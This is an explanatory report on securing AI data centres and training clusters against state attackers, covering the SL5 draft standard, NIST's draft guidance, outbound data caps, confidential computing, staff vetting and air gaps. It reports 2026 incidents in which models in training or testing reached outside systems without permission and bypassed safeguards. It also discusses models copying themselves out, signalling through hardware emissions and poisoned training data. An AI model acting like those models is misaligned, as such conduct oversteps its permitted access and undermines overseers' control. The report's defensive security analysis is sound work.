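One gap is in the management plane, where the controllers on each server connect to central management systems. A compromise there can spread across the whole cluster. FAI recommends treating the management plane as "Tier-0", a label for systems that control all the others. That means isolating its network, restricting access to the controllers, monitoring them where possible and vetting the firms that supply their firmware. In a public cloud, the provider's staff run the management plane, which may serve many customers. A laboratory that rents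 dedicated servers is still exposed unless it also gets a separate management plane.

Firmware is a problem in accelerators, network cards and switches as well as in those controllers. It runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software can monitor little of what it does. FAI notes that few companies make the AI-specific parts, which leaves buyers with little leverage. The remedies are to check firmware with a hardware root of trust, vet suppliers, and set update rules that match the sensitivity of the site.

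*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an adversary could also tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before anyone installs them. The paper, which drew on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, recommends that Western governments map which components come from China and move those supply chains elsewhere. A small laboratory can do little about this by itself, because it buys from the same few vendors as the cloud companies, usually in smaller quantities.

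Standard security tools also work poorly on the fabric. Conventional security equipment inspects traffic where a network meets the outside world, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between the accelerators, and the fabric has no points where operators could inspect it. The fabric also lets machines read and write each other's memory directly, which makes training fast but bypasses the operating systems where security software runs. FAI recommends documenting where a standard control cannot work on the fabric and using a substitute. One substitute is stricter control at the cluster's edges. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that some high-security sites limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. IAPS points out that weights could also leave through the management network, so limiting the main connection is not enough.

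Operators would normally respond to an intrusion by disconnecting the affected machines, but in a synchronous run this can stop everything, just as a failure can. At $2 per chip-hour, idling the 161,000 H100s of the worked example for a day would cost about $7.7 million, which puts pressure on anyone deciding whether a strange log entry justifies a halt. FAI advises operators to write plans in advance for stolen weights, altered checkpoints and corrupted training data.

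Frequent failures also make a training run harder to secure, because developers want to save checkpoints more often and each checkpoint is another copy of the weights to guard. FAI found that existing standards cover checkpoints too thinly. It recommends protecting checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strict control over who can read the files and checks that nobody has changed them.

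As a further safeguard, the company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that would lock weights to approved hardware so that a copied file is useless elsewhere. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026), so the standard remains unproven on a working cluster.

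The last weakness is that hardware gives off electromagnetic signals and draws power in patterns that can reveal secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this, and that secret chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. FAI found that data-centre standards rarely call for adequate protection outside classified settings.

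IAPS also argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in the original design than to add later, and that some are impossible to add later. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers how to close off such leaks in an existing building. It is meant for verifying international agreements on AI, where inspectors would need to intercept almost all of a data centre's communication. A laboratory choosing a site can more easily ask for the protection before construction starts, which a customer renting a share of a finished public cloud can't do.

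### NIST's draft guidance

IAPS recommended that NIST's Computer Security Division work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST centre that works with AI companies, to develop a standard for AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson, who work at these two bodies, published their draft of Special Publication 800-239 on 27 July 2026. It is a preparatory analysis with basic recommendations and no graded levels like RAND's. Special Publication 800-239 starts from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and divides an AI data centre into four zones.

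| Zone | What it contains | Related advice in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Servers, accelerators and the fabric | Hardware checks on firmware; recovery methods that recompute only the lost part of a training step |
| Data storage | Training data, models and checkpoints | Records of who used each dataset and model, and of every version |
| Access | Logins, data transfers and the gateway for users' requests to models | Logs of requests and answers; close monitoring of the gateway |
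| Management | Configuration, monitoring and the security team's tools | Continuous checks for unusual activity |

Across the zones, the draft recommends "zero trust" and human approval of critical actions, such as putting a model into service. Under zero trust, the system continuously checks every user, device and program, wherever it connects from, so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot move freely to the next.

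Much of the threat analysis concerns data centres that serve the public, which face malicious prompts, distillation through large numbers of queries, and floods of requests that overload the service. A research cluster with no outside users avoids most of these threats, whether or not it shares a building. Other threats apply to any training run. Guo and Tomlinson include poisoned training data, tampering with software from public repositories, and insiders. Like Thiergart, they count AI agents among the insiders.

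Guo and Tomlinson's draft describes infrastructure that many customers share, while the FAI study assumes a single user. Both identify management controllers, firmware, suppliers and model theft as major concerns. This supports the view that these problems come from the technology of AI clusters and would persist without sharing.

The two documents may lead to different levels of protection. NIST groups its standard security controls into baselines for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. FAI recommends starting from the high baseline. Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), which adapts 60 controls for supercomputers on top of the moderate baseline. The moderate baseline may suit a university supercomputer, but it looks too weak a starting point for protecting weights that a state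 wants to steal.

The draft also covers only the computing environment. Although it lists suppliers and insiders among the threats, it leaves the supply chain and staff to a related project, along with the site perimeter, the building, and the control systems for power and cooling. A laboratory could therefore follow every recommendation and still have poor physical security.

Comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on 25 September 2026. NIST's page for the draft listed no other version on 24 August, and no revision appears to have come out since the deadline. The guidance is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts and that this one could too once it is final. It also says the draft puts more of the burden on data-centre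 operators than on their customers. SP 800-239 is still a draft, and it contains no test that a provider claiming to follow it could fail.

### The case for a large cloud company

Large cloud companies have some advantages that few laboratories have. They spread the cost of a large security team over many customers, and some design their own hardware. Google, with its TPUs, and Amazon, with its Trainium chips, have more control over what runs inside their servers than a laboratory has over chips it buys. Google also screens its hardware and builds in redundancy to catch silent data corruption, according to Guo and Tomlinson. A new laboratory would have to develop comparable skills while doing research.

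A dedicated cluster also gives the customer more to get wrong. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* covers customers who rent bare-metal machines from a "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. The provider looks after the building, the power and the physical hardware, while the customer becomes responsible for the operating system, the GPU drivers, the data and the weights. This burden is real, though Cisco has an interest in stressing it because it sells products to these customers. A laboratory that leaves a driver unpatched for months may be worse off than in a shared cloud where specialists handle updates.

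The best-funded laboratories have not solved this either. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, agrees that neither company fully meets SL3, Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access. Those steps could slow the companies' work.

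Her assessment gives any smaller laboratory reason to doubt that it would do better by itself. It is weaker evidence for public clouds, since both companies rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers. IAPS adds that private firms tend to spend too little on security because others bear part of the cost of a breach. This applies to cloud companies as much as to laboratories.

Commercial requirements also fall short of what defending against a state attacker would take. Under NVIDIA's list of requirements for AI clouds, providers must keep security logs for at least 30 days. According to IAPS, Chinese state hacking groups have shown they can stay undetected in critical US networks for months or even years. A provider that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost the early evidence by the time it discovered an intrusion that long.

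Some providers are trying to reduce how much customers must trust them. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, acknowledged in an October 2026 press release that a provider may administer its customers' encryption keys, have privileged access to servers and manage the environment where customers' programs run. Its new framework lets customers keep their own keys for stored data and decide when support staff may have access. Hardware can also prove its configuration before it receives the keys.

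These are the company's own claims, and part of the framework is still a plan. CoreWeave "intends" to offer confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed, across processors and the connections between them, starting with selected bare-metal systems. Another part is an assurance that it does not train models on customers' data, though its product chief has said that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises". Even so, a customer with its own keys and a reserved block of bare-metal servers has many of the benefits of a dedicated cluster, and the choice is less stark than when renting meant handing over everything.

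### What exclusive use changes

Exclusive use removes the threats that come from current neighbours: flaws in the software that separates customers, leakage through shared chips, and competition for the network. Tampering by an earlier tenant remains a threat unless the machines are new or the laboratory can verify their firmware. A compromise that begins with another customer can also still spread to the laboratory's cluster through the management plane if the provider uses the same one for both customers.

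A dedicated site still has the risks posed by the vendors' firmware, the uninspected fabric, the checkpoints, the physical emissions, and the people and AI agents with legitimate access. It may even make the weights easier for an attacker to find, since anyone who learns what the building is for knows where they are.

The larger benefit is that a single user can adopt security measures that other cloud customers would not tolerate. A public cloud cannot limit everyone's outgoing data to a very low rate or refuse all remote logins, because it sells fast remote access. A laboratory with its own cluster can choose to accept slow transfers, on-site work and a halt whenever something looks wrong. A laboratory that wants protection from the most capable states needs that freedom, and probably needs a dedicated cluster to get it. One without the staff or patience to apply such measures would probably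 be safer with a reserved block in a large, well-run cloud.

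## What would a cluster that resists a state attacker look like?

The most detailed public design is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads. It describes a cluster with no connection to the outside world, in a building that follows the rules for rooms holding classified material. The cluster's accelerators would keep their data hidden even from the servers that house them. Some of the necessary hardware does not exist yet, and there is no public evidence that any laboratory runs such a cluster.

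Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard appeared in March 2026. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 June 2026 as the date of the latest update. That update changed the text on vetting staff but kept the version number. The updated text comes from an unofficial copy and may change again. The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so it adds requirements to the catalogue's entries and leaves the rest in force. It covers only measures that take years to prepare. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

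### The assumed attacker

The draft uses RAND's definition of an SL5 attacker, an operation on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. This attacker can also use access that a state has developed over decades, possibly including an agent who already works for a supplier.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating AI research completely, which a state would have a strong motive to steal from or sabotage. Such a laboratory would gain more from using the model in its own research than from selling access to it, so it could more easily cut the model off from customers. Much of the design depends on this assumption. A company that earns its revenue from millions of people querying its best model could not keep that model solely on an isolated network.

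The draft covers more than RAND's scale does. It includes the weights of "covered models" (those a laboratory decides need SL5 protection), but also research code, inputs that an attacker could poison and outputs that a rival could use for distillation. It also covers integrity and availability. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically against a model that tries to copy itself out of the cluster, but many of its defences against states would also hinder such a model.

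### A network inside a network

The outer zone, called the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside. It contains one or more weight enclaves, the innermost zones, which house systems with direct access to protected weights.

| Zone | What runs there | Which code may run | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Network | Experiments, less sensitive models, researchers' terminals | Approved code, plus unreviewed code in confined machines | Encrypted links to the laboratory's other SL5 sites |
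| Weight enclave | Training, fine-tuning and running covered models, and study of their internals | Only code that the laboratory has tested and signed | A link to the SL5 Network with a cap on outbound data; no direct link to another enclave |

Researchers are not allowed to write code interactively inside an enclave. They develop it outside, and it is sent in only after being tested and signed. This helps keep an intruder's program off the machines that hold the weights, but it complicates reinforcement learning, in which the model constantly writes new programs that nobody can test and sign in advance. The draft's solution for research experiments is to run model-written code outside the enclave, in confined machines with few privileges. If laboratories handled reinforcement learning the same way, the model's commands would have to cross the enclave's deliberately slow boundary on every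 attempt.

### The cap on outbound data

Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave the enclave, even if an undetected intruder has defeated every software defence. A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long that file would take to leave at different speeds, and how much text the same link could carry at about four bytes per token.

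| Outbound rate | Time for one terabyte | Tokens of text per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 3.1 billion |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million |
| 16 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 500,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 125 kilobits per second | 2 years | 3,900 |

The draft lets each laboratory choose its own limit based on the size of its model and the attacker it expects. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists suitable thresholds as an open question. One megabit per second may be too high a limit to stop an attacker who can keep an operation going for years. At 125 kilobits per second, the theft would take two years, and the model would probably be out of date by then. A thief could halve the time by rounding each weight to four bits, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

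But a thief who filled the link for 93 days would crowd out the laboratory's own traffic, and someone should notice. The draft therefore combines the cap with a running record of bandwidth use and monitoring for hidden messages.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output the laboratory needs. If 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens per second, they produce 16 megabits per second in total, and a link that fast could carry the weights out in under six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If nine tenths of the tokens were reasoning, this would reduce the rate to 1.6 megabits per second and lengthen the theft to 58 days. They also suggest sending out only a high-level plan, which a weaker model outside the enclave would turn into an experiment.

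The cap on outbound data doesn't protect research ideas, which are small enough to get out under it. It also has to cover every path out of the cluster, including the management network and the covert channels that IAPS lists as a possible route for stolen weights.

### Why a run may have to stay on one site

Each weight enclave must be in a single physical facility, and no network may join two enclaves directly. Data too large for the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted storage devices.

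This could rule out training one model at several sites. If a model has a trillion weights and each gradient takes two bytes, each copy of the model has to share two terabytes of gradients at every step. Sending them over a one-megabit-per-second link would take 185 days. Decoupled DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's method for reducing this traffic, still needed 840 times that link's capacity.

A courier could easily carry two terabytes, so the obstacle is delay. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which several sites do reinforcement learning and synchronise their gradients once a day by physical delivery. A 100-day run would then have about 100 exchanges, whereas Epoch AI's hypothetical run of similar length across 23 sites would have 1.8 million. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rule, and they have asked for other approaches.

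They have also asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker at all. The draft allows such links between SL5 sites, outside the enclaves, if the data passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA recently warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

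The rule would not prevent a run the size of Grok 4's, since several existing campuses have enough power for one, but every accelerator in the run would have to be inside an enclave. The 30,000-chip GB200 version of the worked example would fill about 420 racks. The draft does not specify how large a facility may be or whether an enclave needs its own racks, room or building.

### The building

US intelligence agencies handle some of their most sensitive material in rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which have construction rules known as ICD 705. The draft applies a selection of these rules to all spaces that house the SL5 Network. It calls those spaces Red Zones.

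A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber with two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following a colleague in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, and sensors cover every entrance.

Other measures block stray signals that an attacker could use to reconstruct data. Shielding stops radio waves from leaving the Red Zone, and filtered power prevents anyone from reading the computers' activity in the electricity supply. Racks inside a weight enclave need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which reduces a signal to one ten-billionth of its power. These measures are also meant to guard against the model itself, since an advanced AI system might vary a machine's emissions to send a message out.

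These rules were written for rooms where people read and talk, so they may suit a computing hall poorly. Every opening for power, cooling and fire suppression must preserve the barrier, and a site that draws 80 MW needs far more openings than an office. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centres. The existing rules that apply depend on whether the laboratory wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the loss of research ideas.

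A SCIF offers little protection against bombardment. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, and the attacks caused regional outages.

Sabotage can also be much cheaper than that. TIME's *Exclusive Report* covers a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, which claimed that a $20,000 attack could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Its explanation for the long recovery is easier to accept: many critical parts come mostly or only from China and have waiting lists of several years. A laboratory worried about availability may therefore benefit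 more from stocking spare transformers than from building thicker walls.

### Accelerators that do not rely on their host

In an ordinary server, the main processor, or host, starts the accelerators, loads their programs and can read their memory. Anyone who controls the host can therefore copy the weights. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while in use, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about which code and configuration it is running. Thiergart and colleagues propose combining the two roughly as follows.

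1. During manufacture, the chipmaker builds a unique secret key into the accelerator, where the host cannot read it.
2. When the accelerator starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and rejects any that does not. It also records a measurement, a short digital fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded.
3. The accelerator signs the measurement with a protected key. The system that holds the encrypted weights checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved versions.
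4. If everything matches, that system sends the weights in encrypted form. The host passes them along without being able to read them.
5. The accelerator closes part of its memory to the host, decrypts the weights there and starts computing.
6. Before it reopens the memory, it encrypts everything that has to leave. It also encrypts data bound for other accelerators, after each has verified the other's identity.

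An attestation shows that a genuine chip is running known code, but not that the code is free of flaws. A backdoor added during manufacture would bypass every step in the list.

Cloud companies already sell some of this. ITU-T's *Guidelines for large language model data security based on confidential computing* (2026), a work item at the UN's telecommunications standards body, lists Microsoft Azure's virtual machines with confidential GPUs, Alibaba Cloud's encrypted GPUs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but no frontier training runs.

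Thiergart and colleagues identify several gaps between current chips and the requirements in their draft. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. Weights must be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, so the draft requires protection against tampering wherever they are readable, possibly including a mechanism that erases them.

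Current chips also cannot prevent what the draft calls a composition attack, in which an intruder combines individually permitted operations. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of memory, another changes its number format and a third writes results to an output file. Each is harmless on its own, but run in that order they could export the weights.

One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks the order of operations and the host's processor doesn't have to be trusted. The other is to merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. A laboratory could do the second without the chipmaker's help, but its software might become more complicated.

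Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance for AI security. They ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth.

### Vetting and two-person rules

The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the employer checks it against sources a private company may lawfully use. At the top two levels, investigators also interview candidates and their references. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel, and SenL-5 custodians accept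 restrictions that continue after they leave.

Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Software can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

These rules would be expensive to follow in a large cluster. Meta's training run on 16,000 chips was interrupted about every three hours, and some faults need a technician. A secure site would have to vet its repair crews to the highest level or keep custodians available day and night to escort them.

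Private vetting may still be too weak against a state that can spend years preparing an agent. The updated text of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* offers two options. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. Alternatively, a laboratory can adopt the sensitivity levels without the government's participation.

The US government has taken a step towards the first route. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a June 2026 national security memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one form of support. It is still unclear how a laboratory should screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, or how closely it may monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws,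 such as California and Illinois.

### Checks on suppliers

The laboratory keeps a list of its suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and assesses them continuously. It makes suppliers hold their subcontractors to the same requirements. Where the market allows, it buys critical parts from more than one source. It inspects hardware with X-rays and electrical tests before use and periodically afterwards.

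It also tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot access their memory and that they reject unsigned firmware. Sampling should find a feature that fails on every chip, but would probably miss a backdoor in a handful of chips among 30,000.

An attacker can also tamper with training data. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant regardless of the size of the training set. The draft requires screening for all outside data but acknowledges that no available detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

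### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that would only run finished models, not train them. The design strictly divides the system into separate parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most critical components behave as specified. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, so RAND's design leaves out every feature the facility doesn't need.

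RAND concludes that proven technology is enough to build such a facility today, although in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The facility's narrower purpose probably explains much of the difference. RAND also recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so its conclusion does not rest on a working site.

Fixed software and one-way links suit a finished model much better than one in training:

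| | Running a finished model | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Can stay the same for months | Researchers revise it often |
| Weights | Enter once and never need to leave | Change at every step; must eventually leave if the model is to run elsewhere |
| Incoming data | Mostly short requests | Trillions of tokens, new code and new tasks |
| Outgoing data | Mostly short answers | Logs, measurements and test results |

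An inference site could receive requests through one data diode and send answers through another, with both links carrying little enough data to inspect. A training team, however, has to look at what went wrong, change the code and try again, and any change to a verified component could invalidate its proof.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A research laboratory could use one to test a finished model by asking it questions. Studying the model's internals would be harder, because that work constantly needs new code with direct access to the weights.

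### Lead times and cost

Defending against criminals and insiders takes much less time than defending against a state attacker (SL5). RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company should be able to implement in stages within six to 12 months. SL5 takes years, partly because a chip's security features have to be in its design before the design goes to the factory, so buyers can't influence them once the chip is on sale.

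Buildings present a similar problem. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told TIME that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" if nobody can upgrade them to the necessary level of security.

The SL5 Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Under its draft, a laboratory should then be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also from the task force, gives three to six months. Either period is realistic only if the building, chips and vetted staff are ready beforehand.

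The schedule may already be too slow. The Task Force thinks that, on the present course, AI systems will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5. Arnold (2025) also argued, in the opinion article *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, that secure facilities take years to build while models improve within months.

The draft contains no cost estimate. At ordinary commercial prices, the 80 MW version of the worked example would cost about $1.9 billion. An SL5 version would also require shielded racks, guards and escorts, and would slow research. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of these added costs.

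### Will anyone build it?

Some people with experience of high-security work doubt that companies will ever accept such measures. They expect the isolation and the supplier rules alone to make companies refuse. In their experience, organisations that learn what real assurance requires often choose something much weaker and call it equivalent.

Under the draft, a laboratory can have its own chief security officer certify the building, and it selects which construction rules apply and sets its own cap on outbound data. It could still claim to have a cap if it chose a convenient one gigabit per second, which would let a terabyte leave in 2.2 hours.

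The Task Force replies that laboratories do not have to work under SL5 conditions today. They need to start only the slow items now, such as suitable buildings, chip features and a system for vetting staff, so that they can adopt the rest quickly if the threat grows. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report that defined the levels, makes a similar case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* for a national programme that would give the US government and industry the option of SL5.

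This addresses the fear of refusal well, because preparing takes away little of researchers' daily freedom. It addresses the fear of a poor imitation less well. A laboratory in a close race would have to accept slower work just when delay hurt it most, and it could still settle for a diluted version unless someone outside checked.

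## What does it cost to train without a connection to the internet?

The air gap would probably change researchers' daily work more than any other part of the SL5 design. The disruption depends on how much of the laboratory is disconnected. Taking the model's practice tasks offline is easy enough that OpenAI did so for all its frontier training in autumn 2026. Cutting off the whole cluster and the people who use it would probably disrupt work far more, but no laboratory appears to have published measurements of how much it slows research.

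### Three degrees of isolation

People who want to "disconnect the AI from the internet" can mean any of three things.

| Degree | What has no connection to the internet | What may still have one |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tasks | The machines on which the model browses, runs programs and uses other tools | The cluster's own services, such as logging and login systems; staff computers |
| Offline cluster | Every machine in the cluster, including storage and the management plane | Staff computers that can reach the cluster |
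| Offline workplaces | The cluster and every terminal from which staff use it | Separate computers for email and the web, with no link to the cluster |

Offline tasks mainly protect the outside world from the model. An offline cluster also removes the direct routes for weights to leave. Weights could still leave indirectly if an intruder took over a researcher's laptop and used its access to the cluster, so the SL5 draft requires offline workplaces.

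The term "air gap" hides these differences. OpenAI's older post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called the term "underspecified" and said it understated the compromises involved for AI services, which are inherently connected. The company preferred flexible network isolation that would let AI systems work offline.

UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* reports that in September 2026 an anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained on X that almost every post drew five to ten replies that mentioned insecure sandboxes or asked why the company could not just disconnect the model. The engineer answered that training runs need many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments. Disconnecting the model only requires tasks that work offline, and OpenAI announced this change the following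 month. The problem the engineer described is much harder if the researchers and their tools have to go offline too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disconnected

During 2026, models in training or testing at both companies reached outside systems without permission. After one such incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused its frontier training. It resumed on 1 October, and on 23 October it said it had removed live internet access for all frontier models during training (company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*, 2026).

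OpenAI now trains its frontier models in what it calls an "offline world", a large stored and indexed copy of web pages. The models still have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company says that training and "most evaluation" do not need the live internet. OpenAI's announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, says that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they need different precautions from the models that customers use.

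In October, OpenAI's training tasks ran offline, but part of the cluster was still connected. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after an incident in July the company cut back its connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI considered complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still needed outside connections.

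OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, says the company uses sandboxed environments to contain models during research. This is consistent with tasks running offline, but the whole cluster would be offline only if the containment covered every machine, and there is no sign that OpenAI's researchers work inside an isolated network.

On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* also describes a cutoff for all internal evaluations but not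 for training, so Anthropic's change was narrower than OpenAI's. Anthropic also planned to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with strong isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

Both companies were responding to models that accessed outside systems. Running tasks offline does little to stop a state from breaking in, because attackers can steal the weights through the management plane or a researcher's account without using the model's browser.

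### What an isolated team has to replace

A team with internet access uses it dozens of times a day without much thought. The offline replacements below mostly follow the draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

| What a connected team does | What it does behind an air gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads software packages and updates | Keeps its own library of packages, which staff import, screen and test | Delay, including for security fixes |
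| Collects web data whenever it needs some | Imports data in batches through a staging area | Data goes out of date |
| Lets a vendor log in remotely to diagnose a fault | Brings the vendor's technician in under constant escort and logs the visit | Longer repairs, more staff |
| Works from home or any office | Works at terminals in protected offices | Construction, vetting, harder recruitment |
| Gives outside evaluators online access | Has evaluators visit, or screens the tests they send | Fewer and slower evaluations |
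| Copies a finished model to public servers | Has two people approve the transfer and sends the weights out on an encrypted disk | The copy loses the enclave's protection |

A day's delay matters little when a researcher is waiting for a new plotting tool, but when a driver fault stops a run as large as the worked example, each idle day costs millions of dollars. An isolated laboratory would therefore want a fast procedure for urgent repairs, but an attacker who knew about that procedure would have a reason to cause an emergency.

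The draft's screening rules would delay outside evaluations. The draft requires screening of any data that a model might take as input, including prompts and evaluation sets, and screeners must look for jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards). Evaluators need to send in jailbreaks, so the screening system would quarantine a good safety test until a person cleared it.

Isolation also makes it harder to release a model. The SL5 Network is not allowed to contain any system that the public can reach, so customers can use the model only if a copy leaves the network. The cap on outbound data makes a network transfer too slow, so the weights would be moved on a disk. The copy is then no more secure than the data centre that receives it.

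### Screening imported data

Volume is not much of an obstacle to importing training data. Ten trillion tokens of text come to about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few disks, and the draft's bandwidth cap applies only to data leaving a weight enclave. Checking the data is much harder. Thiergart and colleagues set out roughly this procedure:

1. All outside data arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems.
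2. Automated detectors look for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks and other content meant to attack a model. They check text, images, sound, video and code, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data and infrastructure code.
3. Data that passes can move to the internal network. The system quarantines anything that looks malicious or that the detectors cannot decide about.
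4. People review the quarantined data, or a sample large enough to test the detectors, and then clear or reject it.

Reviewing only a sample is hard to avoid. If the detectors flag one token in a thousand from a set of ten trillion, people would have ten billion tokens to read. At an ordinary reading speed of 20,000 tokens an hour, that would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. Most of the data would therefore enter with only automated checks.

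Thiergart and colleagues concede that the machine is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Their draft requires laboratories to isolate incoming data and invest in better detectors, but they are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. A poisoned document can look ordinary and have no effect until a particular phrase appears in a prompt months later. As noted earlier, a nearly constant number of such documents may be enough however large the training set is, so adding clean data may not weaken the attack.

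An air gap protects confidentiality better than integrity. It can stop an intruder from sending commands to the cluster or receiving files from it, but it does not stop the laboratory from unknowingly carrying a poisoned document across. The laboratory also has to screen software, because an attacker could write code that deceives the language models many companies now use to review code.

A stored copy of the web has one security advantage over the live web. The laboratory can check the copy once and then freeze it, whereas the owner of a live page can change it after the check. Freezing also lets researchers repeat an experiment on the same pages.

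### Would researchers have to move to the data centre?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known objection to full isolation. He told Fortune in October 2026 that separating AI data centres from the internet would effectively mean placing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. According to UNN, he called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a Lowyat.NET article, gives a similar account.

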